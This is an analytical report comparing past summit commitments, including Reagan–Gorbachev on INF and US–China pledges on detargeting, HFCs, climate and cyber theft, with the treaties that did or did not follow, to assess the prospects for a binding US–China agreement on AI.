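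Many Western officials credit NATO's missiles with bringing about the treaty. Soviet leaders considered the Pershing IIs, which could reach Soviet territory within minutes, especially threatening. Bohlen and colleagues argue that once the Soviets saw that NATO would deploy its missiles, they preferred losing all their own to living with the American ones. The Soviet record gives this some support, since Gorbachev told the Politburo that western Europe would not agree to remove the Pershings without a large Soviet offer.

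But the deployments don't fully explain the treaty. Their immediate effect in 1983 was to end the talks, and Moscow didn't agree to a separate deal for more than three years. Yakovlev's memorandum, which the National Security Archive calls the most powerful argument for untying the package, dealt mostly with American politics rather than the danger from the Pershings. NATO's missiles gave the United States something to trade, but they did not determine who would lead the Soviet Union or whether that leader would want the trade.

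Trust between the leaders is harder to assess. Jack Matlock, the American ambassador in Moscow at the time, thought the new Soviet position on verification became a symbol of growing trust, which made the treaty possible. The Soviet documents also show a good deal of suspicion. In February 1987 Gorbachev complained to the Politburo of "American insolence" and said Reagan was playing a political game over SDI. In April he called his conversation with Shultz "good but empty", and in October he told Shultz that the Americans were trying to "squeeze as much as possible out of us". He signed the treaty less than two months later. He could evidently make a deal with people he only partly trusted, and the inspections meant he didn't have to rely on their word.

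Bohlen and colleagues list six reasons for the treaty's success, and the joint statement isn't one of them. They cite the political changes, NATO's unity, and the fact that both countries still had thousands of long-range nuclear weapons, so they could give up a whole class of missiles and remain able to destroy each other. They also emphasise that leaders, ministers and negotiators all worked on INF over seven years. The Geneva summit was part of that effort.

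The treaty probably resulted from several of these causes together. The American deployments gave Moscow a reason to bargain, economic trouble made better relations attractive, and Gorbachev was willing to accept terms that his predecessors had rejected. The statement probably helped a little, because it kept the leaders in contact and let officials on both sides know that an INF deal could go ahead of the rest. It was more useful as a sign of where the two sides were closest to agreement, which the leaders correctly identified by naming INF separately from the 50 percent cuts.

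### Vladivostok and SALT II

An earlier summit had produced a much more exact agreement but a worse result. In Vladivostok in November 1974, President Gerald Ford and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed to limit each country to 2,400 long-range missiles and bombers, including up to 1,320 missiles that could carry several warheads aimed at separate targets. They told their officials to turn these limits into a treaty, which they hoped to finish in 1975.

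At Vladivostok, both leaders had accepted precise numbers, diplomats were already negotiating, and there was a target date, so a forecaster would have had better reasons to expect a treaty then than after Geneva. But the two governments then quarrelled over whether the limits covered American cruise missiles and a new Soviet bomber. Ford lost the 1976 election, and his successor, Jimmy Carter, first asked for deeper cuts, which Moscow rejected.

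Carter and Brezhnev signed the resulting treaty, SALT II, in June 1979, four and a half years after Vladivostok. Six months later the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Carter asked the Senate to put off its vote. The Senate never voted on the treaty, so it never became legally binding.

The two countries nonetheless said they would respect SALT II's main limits, and the United States did so for several years. American restraint depended on the president's policy, so a president could end it with an announcement. Reagan, who accused the Soviets of violating the limits, announced on 27 May 1986 that his government would no longer be bound by them. The United States exceeded them that November, when it deployed its 131st heavy bomber equipped for cruise missiles, a year after he and Gorbachev had promised in the Geneva statement to speed up negotiations on nuclear arms.

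The negotiations on strategic weapons also show that a deadline set by leaders may have little effect. When Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty, they told their negotiators to finish a treaty on strategic arms, preferably in time to sign it in the first half of 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bilateral Post-Summit Statement*. The two leaders knew each other, wanted to work together and had just concluded a treaty, but Gorbachev did not sign START I until July 1991, with Reagan's successor, George H. W. Bush.

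### The end of the treaty and the return of the sentence

The INF Treaty had no expiry date, but the right to inspect under it ended in May 2001. Some years later the United States learned that Russia was developing a ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729, and believed it could fly further than 500 km. A former American official wrote in The Foreign Service Journal (2020) that without inspections the treaty was vulnerable to violation. The official had raised the missile with Russian counterparts more than 20 times between 2013 and 2016, and they never acknowledged that it existed.

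According to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance* (2019), American intelligence believed that Russia had exploited an exception in the treaty, which let a country test a missile beyond 500 km from a fixed launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. Russia allegedly did this, then fired the same missile a shorter distance from a mobile launcher, using two kinds of test that each looked legal to develop a banned weapon. Russia later admitted that the missile existed but denied that it could fly more than 500 km, and accused the United States of its own violations.

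Trump announced in October 2018 that he would end the treaty. He cited Russia's conduct and China's large force of intermediate-range missiles, which the treaty did not limit because China had never joined. The United States gave the required six months' notice in February 2019 and withdrew on 2 August. The treaty had been in force for 31 years, and the United States and Russia have not restored its permanent inspections since.

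The sentence about nuclear war has outlasted the treaty. Reagan and Gorbachev repeated it in Washington in 1987 and in Moscow in 1988. On 3 January 2022, the leaders of China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States included it in a joint statement on preventing nuclear war and avoiding arms races. China thus accepted the principle that Reagan and Gorbachev had adopted in 1985.

The five governments did not name a type of weapon to reduce, start a negotiation or set a date. Seven weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine, and Russian leaders then made repeated nuclear threats. The five have not concluded an arms control treaty with one another since, though Trump, Xi and Putin repeated the sentence in Shenzhen in November 2026.

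## What became of US–China leaders' commitments on other subjects

The record of US–China commitments on other subjects is a closer guide to what may happen to the two countries' statements on AI than the example of Reagan and Gorbachev. The United States and the Soviet Union had signed several arms control treaties before those leaders met, while the United States and China have never concluded one with each other.

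The four commitments below concern nuclear targeting, refrigerant gases, climate change and cyber theft. The two presidents announced each one, both governments endorsed the same basic text, and more than ten years have passed, long enough to see the result. People tend to remember the summit promises that led to something, so two treaties from four well-known promises is probably better than the usual rate. The less famous promises at the end of this section help correct for that.

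| Commitment | Behaviour afterwards | Binding rule | Time to the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear targeting, June 1998 | Outsiders cannot tell | None | – |
| Hydrofluorocarbons, June 2013 | Cuts under the treaty | Kigali Amendment, October 2016 | 3 years 4 months |
| Climate change, November 2014 | The United States missed its 2025 target | Paris Agreement, December 2015 | 13 months |
| Cyber theft, September 2015 | Fewer intrusions for a time, then American findings of renewed theft | None | – |

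### Nuclear targeting, 1998

Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin announced in Beijing on 27 June 1998 that their countries would not target each other with the strategic nuclear weapons "under their respective control". The White House's *Achievements of U.S.-China Summit* (1998) and Beijing Review (2009) both include the phrase. At a briefing that day, a reporter asked Clinton's national security adviser, Sandy Berger, whether it referred to weapons on NATO bases in Europe. According to the White House's *Press Briefing by Mike McCurry, National Security Advisor Sandy Berger* (1998), he said it meant all missiles under American control and that he would rather not be more specific. When asked again, he offered to talk about it later.

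The presidents made the pledge at a news conference. They did not sign a treaty or create a body to oversee the pledge.

A missile that is ready to fire normally has its target's coordinates stored in its guidance system. To "detarget" it, a crew removes the coordinates or replaces them with a point in the open ocean. Before the summit, *U.S. Seeks Pact With China on Targeting Missiles* (Erlanger, 1998) reported that experts believed crews could reverse this within minutes. The United States and Russia already had a similar arrangement, and both admitted that it would barely slow a nuclear exchange. Storing warheads away from their missiles would have delayed a launch much longer.

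In *Remarks Prior to Discussions With President Jiang Zemin of China in Beijing* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1998), Clinton said the pledge would eliminate any prospect of an accidental launch, show mutual trust, and send a helpful signal after the nuclear tests by India and Pakistan. The first claim was too strong, because a detargeted missile can still launch by accident, though it should land somewhere harmless. The third reason helps explain the timing, since the tests had taken place only the month before.

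The United States had tried to get the same pledge before Jiang visited Washington in October 1997. China refused unless both countries also promised never to use nuclear weapons first, which American policy did not allow. Eight months later China dropped the condition. Jiang then repeated China's own no-first-use promise right after the joint pledge, and told reporters there was a "full stop" between the two. This let him present them together without American consent.

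No treaty followed the US–China pledge on detargeting. In their January 2022 statement on nuclear war, the five main nuclear powers reaffirmed their earlier detargeting pledges and said that none of their weapons were aimed at one another or at any other state, according to the text held by the American Presidency Project. The US–China pledge has formally lasted for decades, but nobody outside the two armed forces knows whether either country has kept it.

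Diamond's *Sino-U.S. Summit Yields Modest Advances in Arms Control Agenda* quotes critics who called such pledges unverifiable and largely symbolic. To check one, inspectors would have to read the guidance computers of the other country's missiles, and even then their findings would be out of date within minutes. A treaty containing the same pledge would have been just as hard to verify.

Limits on the number of weapons would have been easier to check, but the two arsenals were too unequal. McKeon and Melamed wrote *Engaging China to Reduce Nuclear Risks* when China had an estimated 350 warheads, fewer than the United States had deployed, even without counting American reserves. A ceiling that suited the United States would have left China free to keep building. China's arsenal has grown considerably since then, but it is still much smaller than the American one.

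### Hydrofluorocarbons, 2013

When Barack Obama and Xi Jinping met at the Sunnylands estate in California in June 2013, they agreed to use the "expertise and institutions of the Montreal Protocol" to phase down hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners. Manufacturers had adopted HFCs to replace chemicals that destroyed the ozone layer, but HFCs trap a lot of heat. The White House's *United States and China Agree to Work Together on Phase Down* (2013) estimated that a global phase-down could avoid emissions equal to about 90 gigatons of carbon dioxide by 2050.

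The Montreal Protocol is the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer. China had argued that HFCs did not belong under it, because they do not harm ozone, and that governments should deal with them under the UN climate treaties. That position also suited China, because the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty then in force, limited emissions only for developed countries. The Montreal Protocol requires developing countries to make cuts too, though later and with financial help.

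The two governments got around this in the rest of the Sunnylands sentence, which the American environmental group NRDC quotes in full in *U.S.-China Breakthrough on Curbing Super Greenhouse Gases Called HFCs*. They would keep HFCs within the climate treaties for "accounting and reporting of emissions" but use the Montreal Protocol to reduce them. China could therefore accept the cuts without conceding the principle.

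Hart (2013), in *China's Shifting Stance on Hydrofluorocarbons*, describes the text as a pledge that both presidents signed. It had no legal force and did not specify how much either country would cut or by when, but it did name the treaty they would use, the Montreal Protocol. In September the presidents went further and backed a contact group, a small negotiating group under the protocol. According to the White House's *United States and China Reach Agreement on Phase Down of HFCs* (2013), the group would consider costs, financial and technical support, safety, and an amendment to the protocol.

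In October 2016 the protocol's members adopted that amendment in Kigali, Rwanda. It requires the United States and most other developed countries to cut HFCs by 85 percent between 2019 and 2036. China had to freeze its production and use in 2024 and must cut them by 80 percent by 2045. China joined the amendment in 2021. The US Senate consented in September 2022 by 69 votes to 27, when relations with China were very poor. A treaty that binds both countries can therefore win the two-thirds majority it needs in the Senate.

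The Montreal Protocol made this outcome much easier. Nearly every country already belonged to it, and it had a system for reporting production and a fund that paid developing countries to change their factories. Companies had also developed replacements for HFCs, and the American firms that made these replacements supported the amendment because they expected to sell more. Diplomats still had to agree on a timetable for HFCs, but they could use the treaty's existing system to control them.

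### Climate change, 2014

In Beijing on 12 November 2014, Obama and Xi announced their countries' emissions targets for after 2020. The United States intended to cut its emissions to 26–28 percent below their 2005 level by 2025. China intended to reach peak carbon dioxide emissions around 2030 and to get about 20 percent of its energy from sources other than fossil fuels by then. Both presidents also promised to work for a global agreement "with legal force" at the UN climate conference in Paris the following year.

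The 2014 climate announcement was a joint statement, and the White House's *U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change* (2014) and China Daily's *Obama, Xi agree on climate change plan* (2014) contain the same text. It followed months of bilateral talks, according to the American fact sheet reproduced in IEAGHG's *U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change and Clean Energy Cooperation* (2014). The targets were exact, but each government said only that it "intends" to achieve them.

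Governments adopted the Paris Agreement on 12 December 2015. It is a binding treaty, but most of its duties are procedural. Each country must submit a plan for its emissions every five years and report on its progress, but it does not have to achieve the target in its plan. The 2014 numbers therefore never became legal obligations, and the United States did not break the treaty by missing its 2025 target.

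American politics explain much of this design. Mitch McConnell, who was about to lead the Senate's new Republican majority, called the 2014 plan "unrealistic", according to the Chicago Sun-Times' *U.S., China unveil climate change pact* (2014). Obama had no chance of getting 67 Senate votes for binding targets. In the last hours in Paris, American diplomats insisted on changing one "shall" to "should", so that developed countries would not be legally obliged to set economy-wide targets. Obama could then join by executive agreement. Joining this way also made it easy for a later president to leave, and Trump has withdrawn the United States twice.

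China had its own reasons to cooperate. Coal smoke was making its cities unhealthy, and it already wanted to build up its solar, wind and nuclear industries. A 2030 target for peak emissions, which was approximate, also let its emissions grow for another 15 years. Each president could offer a target that fitted his existing domestic policy, and each plan was worthwhile even if the other country didn't comply.

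### Cyber theft, 2015

A week before Xi's state visit in September 2015, Obama described the alleged Chinese theft of trade secrets as "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit*. His administration had also prepared sanctions against Chinese companies. On 25 September the two presidents announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" cyber theft of intellectual property to give companies a commercial advantage.

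The sentence is in the White House's *President Xi Jinping’s State Visit to the United States* (2015), and China Daily (2015) published it in the same words. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015) also includes a softer version in its technology section, which says that states "should not" do such things. The main sentence is more direct than the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons because each government says in it what it will not do.

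The pledge also has a large exception. Governments could still steal information for ordinary intelligence purposes, which the United States wanted to keep doing. Earlier that year, American officials had discovered the theft of personnel records on more than 20 million people, which they blamed on China. The pledge would not have prohibited that theft, because the thieves were apparently not trying to help a company. To prove a breach, an accuser would have to show who was responsible for an intrusion, that the government knew about it, and what the government meant to do with the data.

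Unlike with the detargeting pledge, the two governments assigned officials to carry this one out. They agreed to hold a ministerial dialogue on cybercrime twice a year, starting by the end of 2015, to review how quickly each answered the other's requests for help, and to set up a hotline for problems with those requests. A separate group of senior experts would discuss how states should behave in cyberspace. The ministers met on schedule in December 2015 and twice more in 2016, and the experts met in May 2016. After Trump took office, the two governments replaced the dialogue with a new one on law enforcement and cybersecurity, which met in October 2017 and then lapsed.

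#### What FireEye measured

The best public evidence on Chinese behaviour comes from *Red Line Drawn*, a report published in June 2016 by the American security company FireEye. FireEye studied 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for the Chinese state. It counted 262 break-ins to computer networks between the start of 2013 and June 2016, of which 182 affected American victims, according to The Diplomat's *Are Chinese Cyberattacks Against US Targets in Decline?* (2016). The number had fallen sharply, and Softpedia's *Chinese cyber-espionage operations at an all-time low* (2016) reported no more than ten attacks a month in 2016. But since late 2015, 13 of the groups had broken into corporate networks in the US, Europe or Japan, or into targets in countries near China.

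The fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge (CIO's *FireEye*), so the pledge can't have started it. Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less* summarises the likely causes FireEye gave: Xi was reorganising the armed forces and bringing their hackers under central control, researchers had publicly exposed Chinese operations, and the US government had taken unprecedented action against them.

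People who accepted the figures disagreed about the main cause of the decline. MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* reports that John Carlin, a former senior Justice Department official, stressed the indictment of five Chinese military hackers in May 2014, which fits the dates well. A critic of the 2015 agreement, writing in Lawfare, acknowledged the decline but pointed to Xi's centralisation of power and his campaign against corruption. Officers who had been taking private payment to steal secrets for companies would have had good reason to stop, whatever the United States did.

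FireEye's count is also an imperfect test of the pledge. It covers only the break-ins that one company could detect, so it could fall if hackers became more careful rather than stopped. It counts the times someone got into a network from outside, but does not show what they took or whether a Chinese company benefited, which is what the pledge was about. Still, MIT Technology Review reported that American intelligence officials privately agreed that break-ins had declined, so the decline was probably real.

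#### The later American findings

The US government said China later broke its 2015 promise not to support cyber theft from companies. In November 2018 the US Trade Representative reported that China was still supporting such theft from American companies. In December the Justice Department charged two Chinese men with hacking dozens of companies on behalf of China's Ministry of State Security, and the deputy attorney general, Rod Rosenstein, said this violated the promise. China denied the accusations.

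The Trade Representative was justifying tariffs on Chinese goods at the time, so that report came from an interested party. The indictment is better evidence because prosecutors described specific intrusions, though no court has tried the two men. It also alleged that the hacking ran from 2006 into 2018, which suggests that some groups never stopped. The work may have moved from the army, whose hackers were clumsy and easy to trace, to the more skilful Ministry of State Security. If so, part of the decline that FireEye measured reflected this move rather than a drop in hacking.

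The pledge probably had some effect between 2015 and 2017. Xi had made it himself, and a public breach by a Chinese officer within months would have embarrassed him. But the threat of sanctions had produced the pledge, and the pledge was most useful while that threat was credible and relations were tolerable. By 2018 the United States had imposed tariffs on China anyway, so China had less to gain by holding back.

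The two governments never tried to turn the pledge into a treaty. A treaty would not have solved the problem of proving who was behind an attack and why. American officials were also wary of binding rules on cyberspace, which might have restricted their own spying. For about two years, the pledge was associated with better behaviour than many treaties achieve. When that behaviour deteriorated, the United States could cite the broken promise but had no legal remedy under it.

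### Did the leaders' words speed up the two treaties?

Both binding agreements came out of multilateral negotiations already under way. Small island states and the three North American governments had been proposing to add HFCs to the Montreal Protocol since 2009 and 2010. The members of the UN climate convention agreed in Durban in 2011 to conclude a new agreement by 2015. The phrase "with legal force" in the Obama–Xi announcement came from that decision. The White House's *U.S.-China Joint Presidential Statement on Climate Change* (2015) refers back to it.

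The case for the leaders' influence is strongest on HFCs. China was the largest producer and, with India and Brazil, had blocked formal negotiations on an amendment, which could hardly have worked unless China changed its position. However, the leaders' statement may only have announced a change that officials had already made. *U.S., China Agree To Reduce Use of Hydrofluorocarbons* (Holland and Eckert, 2013) reports that, according to Obama's national security adviser, officials had done most of the work before the summit.

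Officials may still have finished the work only because the presidents were about to meet. American officials told Erlanger in 1998 that a summit date was a great spur to negotiations and that China tended to make its hardest decisions at the last moment. Even so, the members of the Montreal Protocol took more than two years, until November 2015, to create the contact group that Obama and Xi had endorsed. India and several Gulf states still had objections. The two leaders probably sped up the Kigali Amendment, perhaps by a year or more, but they could not set its timetable.

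The leaders' climate commitments did not affect the date for adopting the Paris Agreement, which the Durban decision had fixed, but the 2015 conference could still have failed. Governments had missed an earlier deadline, in Copenhagen in 2009, partly because the United States and China disagreed about what developing countries should do. The UN climate secretariat said in *World's Two Biggest Economies Give Important Boost towards New Global Climate Agreement* (2014) that the two countries' 2014 announcement gave the conference's prospects a "significant boost" and came months earlier than expected. The secretariat wanted the conference to succeed, so it had reason to sound encouraged.

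The wording of the Paris Agreement is better evidence. Earlier climate texts referred to countries' "common but differentiated responsibilities", which China and others took to mean that rich countries must act first. Obama and Xi added the words "in light of different national circumstances", which allowed a country's duties to change as it grew richer. Article 2 of the Paris Agreement contains almost identical words. The two governments had agreed between themselves how to settle one of the hardest disputes, and the other countries adopted their solution.

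The leaders also sped up the Paris Agreement's entry into force. It could take effect only after at least 55 countries, producing at least 55 percent of the world's emissions, had joined. On 3 September 2016 Obama and Xi formally brought in their countries, which produced about 38 percent of emissions. The White House's *U.S.-China Climate Change Cooperation Outcomes* (2016) called their partnership a major contributor to the agreement, and that is fair with regard to its entry into force. The treaty took effect on 4 November 2016, four days before Trump was first elected. Countries could not give notice to leave for three years, and the notice took another year, so the United States remained a party until November 2020. If Obama had left the decision to Trump, the United States might not have joined.

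### Promises that attracted less attention

Clinton, Jiang, Obama and Xi made many other promises at the same summits. Those below come from the American and Chinese lists of results for 1998 and 2015, except Xi's remark on the Spratly Islands, which the Congressional Research Service reported.

| Promise | Result |
|---|---|
| 1998: start negotiating an agreement on legal assistance in criminal cases | Binding bilateral agreement, signed June 2000 |
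| 1998: China to "actively study" joining the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group that restricts missile exports | China applied in 2004 but has not become a member |
| 1998: seek early agreement on a compliance protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention | The United States rejected the draft in 2001 |
| 2015: work quickly to conclude a bilateral investment treaty | No treaty |
| 2015: end almost all trade in ivory | Both tightened their domestic rules by the end of 2017 |
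| 2015: work together on a protected area in Antarctica's Ross Sea | Binding measure by the Antarctic fisheries commission, October 2016 |
| 2015: Xi's remark that China did not intend to militarise the Spratly Islands | China later installed missiles there |

The Ross Sea proposal fits the pattern of HFCs and climate. An international commission had debated it for years, with China among the countries holding it up, and the members reached agreement about a year after the two presidents endorsed it. The ivory promise resembles the cyber pledge in that both governments changed their conduct without a new treaty between them, but on ivory they wrote the change into domestic law, and outsiders could easily see it.

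The agreement on legal assistance is the exception. The two governments signed it two years after a summit, and it has legal force, so they are capable of concluding a binding bilateral agreement. The White House fact sheet had set September 1998 for the talks to begin. But legal assistance was a much easier subject than AI. Negotiators had models to work from because the United States had made similar agreements with many other countries. Each government promised to help the other collect evidence, with room to refuse, and neither had to limit a technology it considered vital to its security.

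The investment treaty had seemed more promising than any of these. In 2015 the presidents called it "a top economic priority", negotiators had been working on it for years, and the two sides had just exchanged improved lists of industries they wanted to exclude. The treaty was still unfinished when Obama left office, and Trump did not pursue it. In their statements, the leaders had backed it more strongly than they backed the AI talks at Woodside or in Beijing.

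Sometimes a binding agreement has no effect until one side changes its behaviour. The United States and China signed an agreement on civilian nuclear cooperation in 1985, but worries about Chinese nuclear exports kept the United States from carrying it out for more than a decade. Diamond reports that in October 1997 China tightened its policies and promised in writing to end its cooperation with Iran's civilian nuclear programme, and that Clinton then put the agreement into effect.

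## What separates the statements that led to binding rules

Ten of the commitments in the table below are at least two years old, and four of those led to a binding rule that took effect. The four concern missiles, refrigerant gases, climate change and legal assistance in criminal cases. The Washington and Shenzhen statements of 2026 are too recent to count as failures. The Busan meeting is not in the table because neither government reported a statement about AI risk there.

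| Statement | Form | What it would limit | Proposals or talks under way | Named officials and date | Way to see a breach | What each side could trade | Outcome | Time to the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vladivostok, 1974 | Joint statement | Long-range missiles and bombers | Yes | Negotiators, 1975 | Satellites | Equal ceilings | SALT II, signed but never in force | 4 years 7 months |
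| Geneva, 1985 (INF clause) | Joint statement | Intermediate-range missiles | Yes | Negotiators, no date | Satellites, with more to be negotiated | Missiles for missiles | INF Treaty | 2 years |
| Detargeting, 1998 | Shared phrase at a news conference | Where missiles aim | No | None | None | Nothing | No rule | – |
| Legal assistance, 1998 | Official lists of results | Nothing | No | Talks to start in September 1998 | Unanswered requests | Help for help | Binding agreement | 2 years |
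| HFCs, 2013 | Shared text | Production and use of the gases | Yes | None | Reports under the Montreal Protocol | Cuts for money and later deadlines | Kigali Amendment | 3 years 4 months |
| Climate, 2014 | Joint statement | National emissions | Yes | Paris conference, 2015 | National reports | Nothing, only parallel targets | Paris Agreement | 13 months |
| Cyber theft, 2015 | Shared sentence | Theft for commercial gain | No | Ministers, by the end of 2015 | None reliable | Restraint for relief from sanctions | No rule | – |
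| Investment treaty, 2015 | Official lists of results | Barriers to investment | Yes | None | Published rules | Market access for market access | No treaty | – |
| Woodside, 2023 | Two readouts | Nothing | No | None | Whether officials met | Nothing offered | One round of talks | – |
| Lima, 2024 | Shared sentence in two readouts | Machine decisions to use nuclear weapons | No | None | None | Nothing offered | No rule | – |
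| Washington, 2026 | Near-identical passages in two texts | Nothing | No | Bessent and He, November 2026 | None for incidents | Warnings for warnings | No rule yet | – |
| Shenzhen, 2026 | One official's account | AI control of major military operations | No | None | None | Nothing offered | No rule yet | – |

### Which features go with a rule

The next table counts how many of the ten older statements have each feature. A feature that is as common among the failures as among the successes doesn't help a forecaster much.

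| Feature | Of the 4 that led to a rule in force | Of the 6 that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Wording both governments accepted | 4 | 5 |
| A physical quantity to limit | 3 | 1 |
| Proposals or talks under way | 3 | 2 |
| A date for officials to work to | 2 | 2 |
| A way to see a breach | 4 | 3 |
| Something for each side to trade | 3 | 3 |

Nearly every statement had shared wording, so that cannot explain why some led to binding rules. Washington and Moscow had their 1985 statement circulated as an official document of the UN General Assembly, as the Gorbachev Foundation notes. They did the same with their next summit statement, according to the United Nations' *Letter dated 21 December 1987 from the Permanent Representatives* (1987). The second statement set a mid-1988 target for a treaty on strategic arms, which the two governments missed by three years. Still, none of the four binding rules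 grew out of a claim made by only one government. That counts against the Shenzhen understanding on military AI, which only one government has claimed.

The statements that led to binding rules concerned missiles, tonnes of gas and tonnes of carbon dioxide, which are all physical quantities. The commitments that stalled mostly concerned something less tangible, such as where a missile points, why a hacker stole a file, or who made a decision. Before negotiators can agree on a limit, they have to agree on what they are limiting, which is fairly easy for missiles. The US and China have not yet done this for the Shenzhen claim. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm each strike, and neither government has answered.

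All three rules that limited something came out of negotiations or formal proposals that existed before the leaders spoke. The 1985 statement, in the text held by the Reagan Library, refers to "the proposals recently tabled" by both sides. None of the AI statements had a draft rule to refer to. But governments open negotiations when they already want a rule, so the talks may be more a sign of that wish than a cause of the treaty. The legal assistance agreement also shows that two years can be enough to reach an agreement without earlier talks when the subject is easy and other countries have signed similar texts.

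A deadline is a poor guide to whether a statement will lead to binding rules. The leaders at Vladivostok set one and missed it by four years, while the INF clause of 1985 had none. In the 1985 statement, the two leaders gave their most exact instruction on scholarships, sports and other exchanges. They told their agencies to develop specific programmes and promised to review the results at their next meeting, but gave no such order on missiles. Setting a date does seem to get officials to meet. The ministers on cybercrime met on schedule in 2015, but they had no instruction to write a treaty and did not write one.

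The American and Chinese armed forces are still working on a memorandum on preventing accidents, even though the effort has working groups, experienced staff and the leaders' support. Progress has been slow, partly because American officials disagree among themselves. Officials from the two countries held military talks on crisis communications on 2 and 3 November 2026 and on safety at sea from 18 to 20 November, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

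The ability to check compliance is the closest thing in the record to a necessary condition for a binding rule. Every rule that took effect dealt with conduct in which the other side could at least notice a breach. The three older pledges that could not be reliably checked, on detargeting, cyber theft and nuclear decisions, never became law. The statement itself does not have to describe the checks, and the one from 1985 left them to the negotiators. But it matters whether anyone could design such checks, as was clearly possible for missiles.

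Bargains helped produce binding rules on missiles and HFCs, but the climate targets required none because each plan suited its own country. The cyber pledge also came from a bargain, but it didn't produce a treaty. The United States and China have things to trade in 2026. China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in late November, The Straits Times reported, and American chip licences matter to Chinese companies. Both governments have used these in the trade dispute, but neither has offered them in exchange for a rule on AI. Bessent said after Shenzhen that he expected no change in policy on Nvidia's exports, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

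A statement about something both sides can count and check, with proposals already under discussion, is therefore a better sign of a coming treaty than warm wording or a deadline. But ten cases are very few, and these features tend to occur together, since diplomats rarely negotiate for years about something nobody can define. The features also don't guarantee a treaty. Vladivostok had all of them, and the investment treaty had years of negotiation behind it, but in both cases a new president took office before the text was finished.

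### The 747-day comparison

Reagan and Gorbachev issued their statement on 21 November 1985 and signed the INF Treaty 747 days later, on 8 December 1987. The same interval ended on 1 December 2025 counting from Woodside, and on 3 December 2026 counting from Lima. The United States and China are not known to have made a binding agreement on AI in either period.

Formal talks on intermediate-range missiles opened on 30 November 1981, four years before the Geneva statement, and by November 1985 the negotiators knew each other's positions well. The 747 days between the statement and the treaty cover only the end of a negotiation that took about six years, including the Soviet walkout. Measuring the AI statements against those 747 days therefore doesn't show that they have failed.

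Six years from the first American–Chinese talks on AI, held in May 2024, is May 2030. If the old channel ended with the Biden administration and the September 2026 talks in New York were a fresh start, the six years run to September 2032. The 747 days that had passed by December 2026 are not enough reason to rule out a treaty, because the INF Treaty also took longer than that.

The longer interval, six years, may also be too optimistic, because on a strict count it starts only when a government proposes a rule. Reagan announced his zero-zero offer before the missile talks opened, so the negotiators had a proposed rule to argue over from the beginning. In the AI talks, neither government has published a proposal that would limit what it or its companies may do. The United States has proposed a channel for warnings, which is useful but would not set such a limit.

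One treaty's timetable is also a weak basis for any deadline. Nine binding agreements followed the Soviet and US–China summit commitments described so far, including the smaller ones on risk reduction centres, the Ross Sea and legal assistance. Four came sooner than the INF Treaty and four came later, after three to 21 years. The INF Treaty's wait of about two years is therefore fairly typical for a statement that leads to a rule. The silence since Lima should somewhat lower the forecast chance of a binding rule, but much of the possible waiting time remains.

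### Steps, substitutes or reports of an interest

People who follow these summits disagree about what the statements do, and each view has a serious case behind it.

Some people see leaders' statements as steps toward binding rules. On this view, rivals can't agree on a rule all at once, so leaders start with a statement, officials use it to justify a meeting, and each text becomes the starting point for the next. Reagan described the Geneva summit this way in remarks held by the Reagan Library, citing "useful interim results" and saying the United States and the Soviet Union had "established a process for more intensive contacts". Bessent said something similar about AI in November 2026, arguing that as the technology advances, "so will the need to engage in new areas of risk management", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition*.

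HFCs are the best case for this view, because a more detailed text followed the presidents' first one within three months, and a binding amendment followed in 2016. The risk reduction centres also began as a request for a study. China's language on AI has moved in the same direction, from no mention of risk at Woodside, to a single sentence on nuclear weapons in Lima, to general talk of risks and human control in 2026. The delay before officials met also shortened a little, from six months after Woodside to four months after Trump and Xi's agreement in May 2026. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported the plan for the later meeting.

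But each step has to build on earlier ones, and the AI statements mostly don't. The process that began at Woodside stopped after one meeting, and different officials started a new process. When Trump and Xi agreed to a joint text on nuclear war in Shenzhen, they left out the Lima sentence, the only earlier work they could have used.

A harsher view is that statements replace rules. Leaders face pressure to act on a danger, but a rule would make them give up something, such as a faster weapon, a company's profits or a political ally. A statement earns much of the same credit without making them give up anything, so the pressure falls and no rule follows. Trump's conduct in November 2026 fits this view well. On 19 November he told APEC leaders that he opposed global regulation, and the same day Fox News reported him as saying that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to Mint.

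Detargeting is the clearest older example, because the two governments could claim progress on nuclear danger while leaving every warhead in place. The sentence about nuclear war is a similar case. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 (Hilotin, 2026, *'No winners in nuclear war'*). Nine months later, Trump, Xi and Putin repeated the 1985 sentence with no such limit in force and no date for negotiating a new one. According to The Korea Times, Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association called the repetition "positive" but told reporters that "we need much more than rhetoric".

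Showing that a statement replaced a rule, however, requires some sign that a rule was coming. The cyber pledge comes closest because it replaced sanctions that Obama's officials had prepared, but those sanctions were a punishment, not a treaty. No comparable plan for a US–China treaty on AI existed before Woodside, Lima or Shenzhen. If the AI statements have relieved pressure for anything, it is more likely to be domestic regulation than a treaty.

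The remaining view is that statements only reflect interests, which would produce rules with or without a summit. The INF Treaty supports this view because Soviet leaders had reasons other than the 1985 statement for removing the main obstacle in 1987. The Paris Agreement also supports it, because governments had set the deadline in 2011 and each president announced a target he already had reasons to want.

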